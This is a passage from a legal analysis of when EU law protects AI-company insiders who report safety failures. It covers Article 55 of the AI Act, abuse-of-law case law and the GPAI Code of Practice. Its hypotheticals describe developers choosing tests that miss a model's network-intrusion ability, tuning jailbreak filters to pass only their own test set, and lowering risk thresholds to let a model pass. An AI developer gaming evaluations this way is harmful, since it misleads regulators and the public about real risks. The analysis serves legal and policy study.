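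The protection is also limited to employees in California whose work includes assessing or managing risk, and it applies only if they report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with authority over risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and only from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, certain crimes that a model commits autonomously, including cyberattacks, or loss of control. Separately, SB 53 protects any employee in California who reports a violation of the law.

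If the engineer worked in San Francisco, she could use the first of these protections. Testing models for dangerous abilities is risk assessment, and her results concern a model that breaks into networks with little human help. She would have to explain how the damage could plausibly reach a billion dollars, but not what the law required her employer to do about the risk. Explaining the damage might be hard if the model had only attacked small test networks.

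*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, included clear whistleblower protections among the key ways to make AI companies more transparent. Protection that covers only illegal conduct would leave a large gap, because a company can take a serious risk, and violate its own safety policy in doing so, without breaking any law. SB 53 has since narrowed that gap in California. According to METR, the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

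The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, wants legislators to go further. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for the United States, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend protecting reports of dangers to public safety, health and national security, however the harm might come about. They prefer New York's general whistleblower law, which covers dangers to public health and safety, to SB 53, which covers only dangers from listed causes. They also want protection for reports of violations of state and federal law, and for warnings that safety staff give as a routine part of their jobs.

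A defender of the narrow reading can argue that the Directive includes only illegality as a ground for reporting, although legislators know how to protect reports of danger when they want to. Specialists in whistleblowing also treat danger and illegality as separate grounds, and think a good law should include both.

The comparison does not prove much about Article 55, however. Ganz and Koch object to laws based on violations because insiders cannot report a violation "when no law exists to violate". An American employee may need a danger test because nothing obliges her employer to reduce the danger, but Article 55 obliges providers of the most capable models to do so. How much an insider in Europe loses without a danger test depends on how demanding that obligation is.

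### How a provider can break a duty of conduct

A surgeon who never examines the patient has breached her duty of conduct, even if the patient recovers. A provider can similarly breach its duty to mitigate risks even if no harm follows, so the narrow reading is wrong if it implies that every complaint about mitigation is just a difference of opinion.

The clearest failure is not assessing a risk at all, because the provider has then made no judgement that it could ask a court to respect.

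A company can also assess a risk and ignore the result. Article 55 requires adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks" (artificialintelligenceact.eu), so the results should inform what the provider does next. If the tests show a serious danger and the company releases the model unchanged, without recording why it considers the danger acceptable, it has assessed the risk but not mitigated it. The company can reject its testers' recommendations, but it needs a reason, such as a flaw in the test.

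The hardest failure to prove is that the company acted but did too little. Teichmann expects regulators and courts applying the high-risk rules to consider what a competent actor in the field would find suitable and sufficient. A company that does the bare minimum while its competitors do more, or that overlooks an obvious modern safeguard, would be in a weak position. This test suits Article 55 too. The word "appropriate" in Recital 114 supports it. Article 55(2) also implies that means of compliance can be inadequate, because it requires providers that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".

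In the Bulgarian case, the CJEU accepted that an organisation has some discretion in choosing its security measures. But it held that a national court must examine the substance of those measures, including how the organisation applied them and their "practical effects" on security, rather than defer to the organisation or consider only its intentions. The data protection rules give judges more guidance than Article 55 does, because they expressly require "appropriate" measures and list factors such as cost and the state of the art. Even so, the judgment shows that a duty of conduct can be demanding. The agency had to prove that its precautions were appropriate, although it did not have to guarantee that hackers would never get in.

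Article 55(1)(b) probably works in much the same way. It sets a minimum that any competent provider would meet and lets companies choose how to act above it. A report that a company should have made a safer choice therefore describes a breach only if the choice it made fell below that minimum. The Digital Services Act decisions against Temu and AliExpress suggest that the Commission may set the minimum fairly high.

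### Two researchers and a biological risk

Two researchers at different companies might both worry that a new model could help people make biological weapons. Recital 110 lists this kind of risk, including that models can lower barriers to developing weapons, so neither company can say the risk falls outside Article 55.

The first researcher thinks her company's threshold is too lax. The company will withhold a model only if tests show that novices using it can complete most steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure, whereas she would withhold one that helped them with any of the difficult steps. The company consulted outside biologists, ran the tests properly, recorded her objection and explained why it disagreed. She may well be right, in which case the consequences could be terrible. But the company has assessed the risk and made a considered decision, and by reporting it she would be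 asking the AI Office to prefer her judgement to the company's. On the narrow reading the company's decision is not a breach, and it is hard to find anything in Article 55(1)(b) that makes it one.

Her position would be stronger if the company had raised the threshold the week after the model crossed it, with no new evidence, because that would look a lot like ignoring the result. It would also be stronger if the threshold were so high that the model would have to design and produce a weapon without human help before the company acted. If no other serious developer would accept such a rule, she could argue that it falls below the minimum. Whether a company breaks the law by departing from a threshold in its own safety framework is a separate issue that depends on the status of the Code of Practice.

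The second researcher knows that his company never ran its biological evaluation because the team ran out of time. The release checklist has a blank where the result should be. He has no idea whether the model is dangerous, but he has a much stronger case than the first researcher because the company has not evaluated the model for this risk or assessed the risk in any other way. The company's best defence would be that it made a reasoned decision to rely on tests of an earlier, very similar model, which might count as an assessment, but the blank on the checklist suggests that nobody made such a decision.

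The researcher with the more frightening information therefore has the weaker claim to protection. That is a reasonable criticism of a law meant to expose serious risks, and it explains why Ganz and Koch want danger alone to be enough for protection. But it does not show that the narrow reading of the current law is wrong.

The engineer falls between the two, because her company did act but its filters often fail. Her case depends largely on how the company responded to her results. If it decided to offer the model only to vetted customers and to watch for attacks, she and the company disagree about whether that is enough. If the release plan does not mention the failures, she can report that her employer found a systemic risk and ignored it.

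## The case that defeating the purpose of the rules is enough

The widest reading of the law relies on the second half of the Whistleblower Directive's definition of a breach, Article 5(1)(ii), which covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. This seems to let an insider avoid the main difficulty with Article 55 of the AI Act, which is that it does not specify how much mitigation is enough. She would have to show only that her employer's conduct defeated the purpose of Article 55, not that it fell below a legal minimum.

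How much this helps her depends on what counts as defeating the rules' purpose. On a broad reading, any conduct that frustrates the AI Act's safety aims is reportable. On a strict reading, conduct defeats the rules' purpose only if it is an artificial arrangement that meets a test the Court of Justice developed in disputes over subsidies and tax. The strict reading comes from Recital 42 of the Directive (Official Journal of the European Union, 2019), under which breaches include "abusive practices, as defined by the case law of the Court".

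### Starch and call centres

The test comes from the European Court of Justice's *Emsland-Stärke GmbH v. Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2000). In 1987 a German company exported starch products to Switzerland and collected export refunds, which were subsidies for farm products sold outside the European Community. The buyers were two Swiss companies with the same address in Lucerne and the same managers. As soon as the starch cleared Swiss customs, it went back to the Community unaltered and by the same means of transport. The round trip was profitable because the export refund was about twice the subsidy for producing starch at home and import duties were particularly low. The German customs office demanded about DM 320,000 back.

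Emsland-Stärke had met every formal condition for the refunds. The Court held that the company could still lose them if the purpose of the rules had not been achieved and the company had intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for obtaining it. The facts already showed that the refunds had not served their purpose. The Court left the question of intention to the German judges, who could look for collusion between the exporter and its buyers. Emsland-Stärke maintained that it had not known what the buyers would do with the starch. If that was true, there was no abuse, even though the purpose of the rules had been defeated.

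The European Court of Justice applied a similar test to value added tax (VAT) in *Halifax and Others* (2006). A business normally charges VAT on its sales and reclaims the VAT on its purchases. Banks charge no VAT on most of their services and so can reclaim very little. Halifax, a British bank, could recover less than 5% of the VAT on its purchases, and it wanted to build four call centres.

Halifax lent the money for building work to a subsidiary, which ordered the work from a second subsidiary, which hired the builders, rather than hiring them itself. The first subsidiary also sold Halifax a small amount of taxable building work and put off its tax-exempt lease deals until the following tax year. This formally made the first subsidiary a taxable business that could reclaim the VAT it paid. On 29 February 2000 it paid the second subsidiary £44.8 million in advance, and for the accounting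 period that ended that day it claimed back almost £6.7 million in VAT. Halifax itself could have recovered at most about £330,000 of that.

The Court accepted that these were real transactions for VAT purposes, even if their only aim was to save tax. But it held that a company has no right to deduct VAT if the transactions behind the claim are an abusive practice. A practice is abusive only if it formally complies with the rules but produces a tax advantage contrary to their purpose, and objective evidence shows that the essential aim was to obtain that advantage. A judge may therefore infer the aim from how artificial a scheme is and how closely the companies are linked. In Halifax's case, the directors had given evidence that the sole purpose was to avoid VAT.

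The judgment also protects companies. They may arrange their business to pay less tax, and there is no abuse where the activity may have "some explanation other than the mere attainment of tax advantages". A finding of abuse does not lead to a penalty, which would need a clearer legal basis. Instead, the company loses the advantage, and the authorities treat it as if the artificial transactions had never happened.

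Applied to the AI Act, this suggests that a provider using an artificial scheme to escape Article 55 would still have to comply with that article, but that the Commission could not easily fine the provider for the scheme itself. An employee who reported the scheme could still qualify for protection, because a reportable breach need not lead to a fine.

### Which reading the Directive supports

The wording of Article 5(1)(ii) favours the broad reading because it does not mention an artificial arrangement, an advantage or an intention. The legislators did refer to a company's aims in Article 2(1)(c), which in the EU's consolidated text covers tax arrangements "the purpose of which is to obtain a tax advantage". They could have put a similar phrase into the definition of a breach but did not. The definition also covers omissions, whereas Halifax and Emsland-Stärke both concerned deals that somebody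 had set up.

Recital 42 is evidence against the broad reading, because its reference to the Court's case law would have little point if the legislators had wanted something much wider. The recital does paraphrase abusive practices as acts or omissions that look lawful in form but defeat the law's purpose, without mentioning the company's aim. A supporter of the broad reading could say that the legislators deliberately dropped the company's aim from the test. It seems more likely that they were summarising the doctrine than rewriting it, because the recital expressly leaves the definition to the Court.

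The European Commission also appears to take the strict view. Its *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024), a report on how Member States had written the Directive into national law, describes breaches of this kind as "the cases of abuse of law". The Commission's main concern about states that had left them out was the effect on reports about corporate tax. Germany's whistleblower statute likewise uses the word *missbräuchlich* (abusive) for conduct that defeats a rule's purpose. Koivula and Koch tell potential whistleblowers that the "spirit of the law" counts, but even they explain this as covering attempts to circumvent the letter of the law, which is close to the strict reading.

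The broad reading would also make much of the Directive's structure redundant. The researcher who thinks her company's threshold for biological risk is too lax could say it defeats the purpose of Article 55, and almost anyone who thought a model too dangerous to release could make the same argument. Danger alone would then be a ground for reporting, which the legislators did not provide for.

On balance, the strict reading is the better one, although the Court of Justice has not ruled on it. It is less harsh on insiders than it sounds, because judges infer the aim of a structure from objective facts. An employee will rarely know why her managers chose a particular structure, but she may well have seen some of those facts.

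Article 87 of the AI Act is a further obstacle because it applies the Directive to "infringements" of the Act. A company's lawyer could argue that an abusive practice complies with the wording by definition, so it is not an infringement and the purpose limb never applies. The German versions of the two laws weaken this argument because both use the same word, *Verstöße*, where the English has "infringements" in the Act and "breaches" in the Directive. All the language versions are equally authentic.

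A second possible answer comes from Halifax. If a court disregards the artificial part of an arrangement, the provider was subject to Article 55 all along, and any failure to comply with it infringed the Act. This reasoning applies only to abuse as the Court defines it. Anyone relying on the broad reading would still have to explain how conduct that complies with the Act and involves no artificial scheme can infringe it.

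### What the AI Act is for

Both readings require a judge to decide the purpose of the rules, and Article 1 of the AI Act gives several. The Act is meant to improve the functioning of the internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy, human-centric AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and "supporting innovation". Recital 1 repeats the list and adds the free movement of AI-based goods and services.

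The Act's aim of supporting innovation is a serious problem for the broad reading. A company that quickly releases a powerful model with modest safeguards may be working against the Act's safety aims while serving its aims of uptake and innovation. Article 1 does not rank these aims, so a judge would have to decide which comes first before finding that the company had defeated the Act's purpose.

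An insider can answer that the Directive refers to the purpose of "the rules", not of the whole law. The relevant rule is Article 55, and its purpose is much easier to state than the whole law's. It is meant to make providers find and reduce systemic risks. This is a good answer, and it makes the purpose limb more useful than it would seem from Article 1 alone.

But the legislators' concern for innovation also shaped where the heavier duties begin. Under Recital 109, obligations should be proportionate to the type of provider. The Act therefore allows a small developer to build a less powerful model to avoid the cost of Article 55, much as a taxpayer may choose the cheaper of two lawful transactions.

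### Four ways to avoid the duties

Suppose a company plans a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 at which the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Building a smaller model to save money or avoid the heavier duties is neither unlawful nor abusive. The model really is smaller, so it is not an artificial arrangement. The threshold is also only a presumption. If the company's own tests show that the model matches the most advanced ones, it belongs in the higher class under Article 51, however much computation its training used. Article 52 then requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks, and failing to do so would be an ordinary infringement.

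Miscounting the computation used to develop a model would also be a breach. Under Recital 111, the total includes all computation used to make the model more capable before deployment, including pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. A company that spent 9 × 10^24 operations on pre-training and 3 × 10^24 on fine-tuning has used 1.2 × 10^25, and it cannot stay below the 10^25 threshold by reporting only the pre-training figure.

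An abusive version would look more like Halifax. A subsidiary trains the model with 9 × 10^24 operations and sells it to its parent, which adds another 3 × 10^24, and each company claims to be the provider of a separate model below the threshold. A court might add the two figures. If it accepted that there were two models and two providers, it would still have to ask why the group had split the work. If the split had no commercial reason and the finished model was the kind that the heavier duties were written for, the arrangement would probably meet both parts of the Court's test. An engineer who had seen a planning document that gave the threshold as the reason for the split would have strong evidence. The case would be much weaker if the subsidiary had its own customers and a real business.

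Choosing evaluations that are known to miss a capability is usually unlawful already. Suppose staff have found that a model breaks into networks when it has hacking tools and several attempts, and the company decides to test it officially with no tools and one attempt. Article 55 requires adversarial testing that aims to identify systemic risks. A company that chooses a test because it will not find one is not meeting that requirement, so an employee who reports this doesn't need the purpose limb. She might need it if the company had used a published, standardised test that everyone in the field knew to be out of date, and could argue that this satisfied the wording of the Act. She would then argue that the company had complied in form but had picked the test to get a clean result. If the company had picked the test because it was short of time and honestly thought it adequate, there would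 be no abuse, though the test might still fall below the state of the art.

A company gains even less by relabelling an incident. The provider's duty to report an event depends on whether it meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, not on whether the internal log calls it an "incident", an "anomaly" or "unexpected customer behaviour". Relabelling may still matter, because the Directive also protects people who report attempts to conceal a breach. If the company's lawyers concluded that an event was reportable and an employee was then told to change its label, that employee would have information about both the breach and the concealment.

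The purpose limb could matter where a company arranges not to learn the details of serious incidents. For example, it might tell customers to report harm only by telephone to a contractor, who passes on a monthly total without details. The company could then say that it had no relevant information to give the AI Office. A judge might find that this arrangement infringes the duty to keep track of serious incidents. If not, it is a plausible case of abuse, unless there is another reason for the arrangement, such as protecting patients' medical records.

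Delaying a release to postpone the duties is the easiest case to defend. A company might finish a model in November but hold it back until March because it isn't ready to comply with Article 55. It gives up four months of sales, and the model reaches the market only when the company can meet the rules. That is neither unlawful nor abusive, at least if the model isn't used in the meantime. If the company uses it internally, whether the duties apply before release is a separate question.

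Hurrying a release could be more suspicious, for example if a company sold a bare version of a model to one friendly customer in July 2025 purely so that the real product could qualify for the extra two years that Article 111 gives to older models. The European Court of Justice's *Press Release No 15/06* (2006) describes a comparable case decided on the same day as Halifax. BUPA, which ran private hospitals, had arranged to pay in advance for drugs and prostheses before a less favourable VAT law took effect. The Court held that payments for goods described only in general terms, which the buyer could still change or cancel, did not bring the tax forward, so it did not have to find an abuse. A judge could likewise hold that the model sold to the friendly customer was not the model the company later sold to everyone else.

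These examples suggest that the purpose limb adds most where the Act sets a precise cutoff, such as a compute threshold or a date, because a company can arrange its affairs to fall on the favourable side of it. The limb adds less to duties such as testing and mitigation, which the Act already defines largely by their aims.

The purpose limb therefore gives little help to the engineer whose employer built poor filters. Such filters are not an artificial scheme, and her better argument is still that her employer has not done enough to mitigate the risk. Her position would change if she found that the company had tuned the filters to block the exact requests in its own test set, but not reworded versions, so that it could report a high success rate. Even then, she could probably argue that the company had failed to mitigate the risk, and use the purpose limb as a second argument in case a judge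 disagreed.

### National laws that leave the purpose limb out

Even that second argument may be unavailable to some workers. In its 2024 report, the European Commission found that several Member States had transposed the definition of a breach too narrowly, in particular by omitting conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. Several had also omitted the Directive's coverage of other matters an AI insider might need to report, such as reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to occur and attempts to conceal a breach.

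The Commission did not name the states that had left out the purpose limb. They are among the 24 it assessed, which had all declared their transposition complete by 17 December 2023. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had not. Germany is presumably not one of the unnamed states, since its statute has an express provision on abusive conduct. Elsewhere, a worker has to check how her own country's statute defines a breach.

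There is little public evidence of how much has changed since. All Member States had adopted a transposition law by June 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Protecting whistle-blowers in the EU*, but the Commission's complaint was about laws that already existed. Nowers reported in *Conformity Check* that civil society groups had begun to complain to the Commission about particular countries, including Germany. The Commission promised to bring infringement proceedings where necessary and to publish another report by the end of 2026 that would consider extending the Directive to more laws. In August 2026, the European Commission's *Protection for whistleblowers* still listed the July 2024 report as its latest and gave no information on which states had corrected their definitions.

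The omission will make no difference to some workers, because national law goes further than the Directive in other ways. The Commission found that a few states protect people who report any breach of EU law, and that several protect people who report any breach, or any serious breach, of national law that may harm the public interest. French law also protects people who report a threat to the general interest, so an engineer in Paris might not need to prove any breach.

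In a country with neither the purpose limb nor a wider ground of this sort, the worker has a harder case. A directive binds Member States, so she cannot rely on it directly against a private employer such as an AI developer. The Court of Justice applied this rule in *Faccini Dori* (1994), when it refused to let a consumer enforce an untransposed directive against a private company.

She can still ask the national court to interpret the national statute in line with the Directive as far as possible. If the statute protects reports of "unlawful" conduct, she can argue that an abusive practice is unlawful because EU law treats the company as bound by the duty it tried to escape. A judge could accept that without straining the statute's wording. But the court's obligation to interpret the statute this way does not require it to contradict the statute. If the statute expressly limits protection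 to violations of specific provisions, or the legislature plainly meant to exclude abuse, the argument will probably fail.

Article 87 may strengthen her case, because a regulation, unlike a directive, can bind private companies directly. She could argue that by applying the Directive to reports about the AI Act, Article 87 also applies the Directive's full definition of a breach to her employer. The employer would reply that Article 87 only refers to the Directive, which still tells Member States, not companies, what to do. No court has settled the point, and relying on her argument to hand over confidential documents would be risky.

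If all this fails, she can sue the state. Since *Francovich* (1991), people have been able to claim damages from a Member State that failed to transpose a directive properly, if the directive was meant to give them rights, the failure was sufficiently serious and it caused their loss. A government that had left out half of a short definition would find it hard to argue that the mistake was excusable. She would still have to show that her report described an abusive practice and that a correct statute would have protected her. If she won, she would receive compensation, probably years later, but would not get her job back.

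## Whether departing from the Code of Practice breaks the law

Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but sets no standard for how much mitigation is enough. Under the more specific General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a company that signs the safety chapter agrees to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and to release a model only if the risk stays within that limit. If the company breaks that commitment, an insider has a firmer basis for a report than her own opinion of the model's filters.

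The Code is voluntary and is not part of the AI Act. Departing from it is not in itself an infringement, though it can be strong evidence of one.

### What the Code is

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that cover providers' duties under Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission published the current Code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Only the safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk; the other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

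On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, on which the Member States sit, separately found the Code adequate.

Neither decision turned the Code into law. Article 56(6) originally allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the code general validity across the Union. The Commission had not approved the Code this way when Parliament and Council abolished the power in July 2026. Under the new Article 56(6), in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission only assesses whether a code covers the duties and publishes the result. The reason given in Recital 41 is that codes of practice have "limited legal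 effect".

The text has not changed either. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still contained the July 2025 version and listed no revision. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended regular updates, for example every two years, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. On that schedule, the first update would be due in mid-2027.

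### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

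Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that it created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. The list has also shrunk. Euronews counted some 26 companies among the first to sign, and a few small firms, such as Accexible, have since disappeared from it.

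Most of the companies on the list probably have no model that falls under Article 55. The drafters of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have such a model. Other companies can also sign the chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An insider therefore needs to check whether her employer's model falls under Article 55 as well as whether the company has signed.

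### Three ways to show compliance

Article 55(2) gives a provider three ways to show that it meets its duties. It can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, comply with such a standard, or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

A harmonised standard would protect a company best. A European standards body writes this technical specification at the Commission's request, and a provider that complies with it has a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats the provider as meeting every duty the standard covers unless someone proves otherwise. No such standard appears to exist yet for Article 55.

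A code of practice gives no such presumption, as Recital 41 of the Omnibus confirms. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) likewise states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory can offer its adherence as evidence, and the Commission or a judge can weigh it against other evidence, such as an engineer's test results.

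Signing the Code still has a practical advantage. The Commission has already found the Code adequate, so a signatory mainly has to show that it followed the Code. A provider that uses its own method also has to persuade the Commission that the method is adequate.

The Omnibus did not amend Article 55(2), which still requires alternative means of compliance from providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the Commission can no longer approve one by implementing act. Read literally, Article 55(2) would leave even signatories without a code to rely on. Under Recital 41, however, providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, but that provision deals with authorised representatives, so the legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2). A court would probably allow providers to rely on codes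 assessed as adequate, because otherwise the Code would have no purpose for the riskiest models.

### How a signatory decides whether to release a model

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will assess, accept and mitigate systemic risks. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market (Measure 1.1) and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it (Measure 1.4). If the engineer's employer has signed the Code and plans to release its model in two weeks, it should already have confirmed its framework.

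Measure 1.2 then requires a full risk assessment before release. The company first identifies the systemic risks its model could pose, using a list of risk types in an appendix and information about similar models and past incidents. It then analyses each risk, which involves testing the model with methods that are at least state of the art, working out how harm could occur, and estimating how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate" or "critical".

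Next, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. To do this, it normally needs risk tiers, which are measurable levels defined by what a model can do. One tier for cyberattacks might begin when a model can break into a small, poorly defended network, and the next when it can break into a large company's network without human help. At least one tier must be above the model's current abilities. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes these tiers as a form of pre-commitment, because the company has to choose its limits in advance rather than around release.

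Measure 4.1 also requires the company to leave a safety margin that allows for the possibility that the tests understated the model's abilities, that the model will improve after testing, and that users will get round the safeguards.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and then repeat the assessment. The measure also applies to developing and using a model, so it can apply before the model is on the market.

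Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards to be appropriate, including "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) as an example of such pressure. Filters that fail whenever someone rewords a request do not meet this standard. The measure sets no pass rate, but it is far more specific than the word "mitigate" in Article 55.

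Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a report that includes its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the results of all relevant tests, and the limitations of the safeguards. An insider can compare this report with what she saw.

The framework must also show who is responsible for these decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), a study of Commitment 8, lists four roles that each company must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, as a lawyer would interpret legislation. This suggests that the Commission takes the Code's text seriously, but interpreting a voluntary commitment this way does not make it binding.

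### A signatory that breaks its own framework

Suppose the engineer's employer has signed the Code. The company's framework forbids selling a model that can break into corporate networks unless the model's filters stop 99 in 100 dangerous requests during adversarial testing. The filters stop 80 in 100, but the company keeps to its release date.

The company has broken its commitment under Measure 4.2, but that alone does not infringe Article 55. The framework is a company document and the Code is a voluntary text by outside experts, so neither is a Union act covered by the Whistleblower Directive. Article 101 of the AI Act supports this conclusion, because it does not list breaking a code of practice as a ground for a fine.

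The broken promise is nevertheless strong evidence of a breach. The hardest part of the engineer's case was showing that stopping four requests in five is not enough, and here her employer has already said so in a document it gave to the AI Office. Article 55 imposes a duty of conduct. If a company sets a limit, sees its model fail to meet it and releases the model anyway, it appears to have assessed the risk and ignored the result. The company also cannot use the Code to demonstrate compliance on the point where it departed from the Code.

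The company may still have a defence if, for example, it sold the model only to vetted customers, which the Code lists as a possible safeguard. It would have broken its framework, at least formally, but might have reduced the risk more than better filters would have. Whether it infringed Article 55 would depend on how well the vetting worked.

Some departures from the Code are very weak evidence that a company failed to mitigate a risk, such as sending its framework to the AI Office after eight business days instead of the five the Code allows. The Commission also accepted in 2025 that signatories might need time to put every measure in place, particularly on cybersecurity, so a gap in the autumn of 2025 is weaker evidence than the same gap today.

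A breach is much easier to show if the company lied about what it did. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that replies with incorrect or misleading information. If the company replied that it had followed its framework, an employee who knows this is false can report an infringement without proving that the filters were inadequate.

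### A signatory that follows the Code and leaves a serious risk

A signatory can follow the Code and still infringe Article 55, because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But an insider would find such an infringement difficult to prove.

If a serious risk remains, the company may not really have followed the Code. Each signatory sets its own risk tiers, but they must be appropriate, and the company must justify how they keep the risk acceptable. A company could hardly meet that requirement if its tiers called for action only once its model could design and produce a biological weapon unaided. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so a company cannot easily defend such a tier by pointing to the Code's literal wording.

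A researcher who thinks her company's carefully reasoned biological threshold is too lax has a harder case, and her position is weaker still if the company also followed the Code. The Commission has publicly found the Code adequate, and the company could argue that it was entitled to rely on that finding. EU law protects legitimate expectations when an institution has created them by giving precise assurances, though a general opinion on the Code might not be precise enough. On these facts there is probably no breach, and the remaining risk is only weak evidence of one.

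The researcher's case would be stronger if the company learned something new about the risk and did nothing about it. Measure 7.2 requires the model report to describe foreseeable conditions in which the company's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Suppose the company wrote in the report that it relied on filters to block questions about growing dangerous viruses, and a month after release its own staff found a simple way around them. If the company left the model unchanged, it could no longer rely on its original assessment, because both the Code and Article 55 require it to keep managing the risk. The researcher could report that failure without challenging the original threshold.

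The Commission's opinion does not bind a national judge deciding whether a particular company complied, so a judge could in principle find a breach even if the AI Office was satisfied. But few labour courts are likely to want to second-guess the specialist regulator on how to test an AI model, so relying on such a finding would be risky for an insider.

### A provider that ignores the Code

Meta does not break the law by ignoring the Code, but it still has to comply with Article 55. If Meta has its own effective method of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, not signing the Code is neither a breach nor evidence of one.

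Article 55(2) places an additional requirement on providers outside the Code, who "shall" demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. An employee of such a provider could argue that having no documented method infringes this paragraph as well as the duty to mitigate. It is unclear whether the provider must volunteer its method or only explain it when the Commission asks. The difference may no longer matter much for a company that has received one of the AI Office's requests.

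Mätzler says the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, the Office expects somewhat more than the Act, which requires adequate means of complying with Article 55, not with the Code's chapters. A provider could replace the Code's risk tiers with a different method and still meet its duty.

An insider could also use the Code as evidence of what a competent provider does. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI have all agreed to make their safeguards robust against jailbreaking. If the insider's employer had not signed the Code and had never tested its filters against reworded requests, the insider could point to those companies to show that the employer had fallen below the minimum.

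A company's lawyer would argue that the Code sets a standard above the minimum. METR (2025) notes, in material for a sample framework, that the Code's definition of "state-of-the-art" refers to practice that "goes beyond best practice". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time. A provider could miss several of the Code's measures and still be as careful as most of its competitors.

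That reply works better for some measures than for others. The Code also requires companies to forecast when their models will reach the next risk tier, and few may yet be good at this, but checking whether simple rewording defeats a filter is basic testing. The reply may also weaken over time. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI has outlined how its safety and security work aligns with the Code. As more developers adopt the same practices, a company outside the Code will find it harder to call them exceptional.

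### A framework weakened before a release

A company might change its framework rather than break it. Suppose the engineer's employer sees that its filters stop only 80 requests in 100 and, a week before the release, lowers the required figure from 99 to 75, which lets the model pass.

The Code allows companies to change their frameworks, and they sometimes should. A test may turn out to measure the wrong thing, or a new safeguard may make an old limit unnecessary. But under Measure 1.3, a company must keep its framework at least state of the art and record how and why it changed. It must also send the AI Office the updated version within five business days of confirming it. A company must confirm its framework two weeks before release, but the Code does not make clear whether this rule also applies to later updates. If it does, a change made in the final week before a release comes too late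 for that release.

The company's reasons therefore matter more than the change itself. If the log shows that the old test counted harmless requests as dangerous, and that the new figure corrects for this, there is neither a breach nor evidence of one. If only the model's score changed, the company has probably departed from the Code, because it can hardly justify the new limit as appropriate. Such a change is about as strong evidence of a breach of Article 55 as openly breaking the framework, and may be stronger, because rewriting the limit suggests that the managers knew the model did not meet it.

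The engineer could also argue from the abuse cases. Article 55(2) gives signatories an advantage under Union law by letting them use the Code to demonstrate compliance. A company that rewrites its limit solely to keep that advantage resembles the starch exporter, which met the formal conditions for a refund but defeated the refund's purpose. No court has applied the doctrine in this way, and a judge might find a voluntary code unsuitable as a basis for it. This argument should therefore be secondary to the simpler one that her employer found a risk and did not mitigate it.

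She would find a messaging thread very useful if it showed someone asking what figure would let the model pass. Earlier versions of the framework would also be very useful, especially if the company's change log leaves out the real reason for a change.

### Fines and the American alternative

Article 101 refers to codes of practice only in connection with the amount of a fine. Once the Commission has found an infringement, it must take into account the commitments the provider made under a code. Signatories expected this to help them, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they were likely to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

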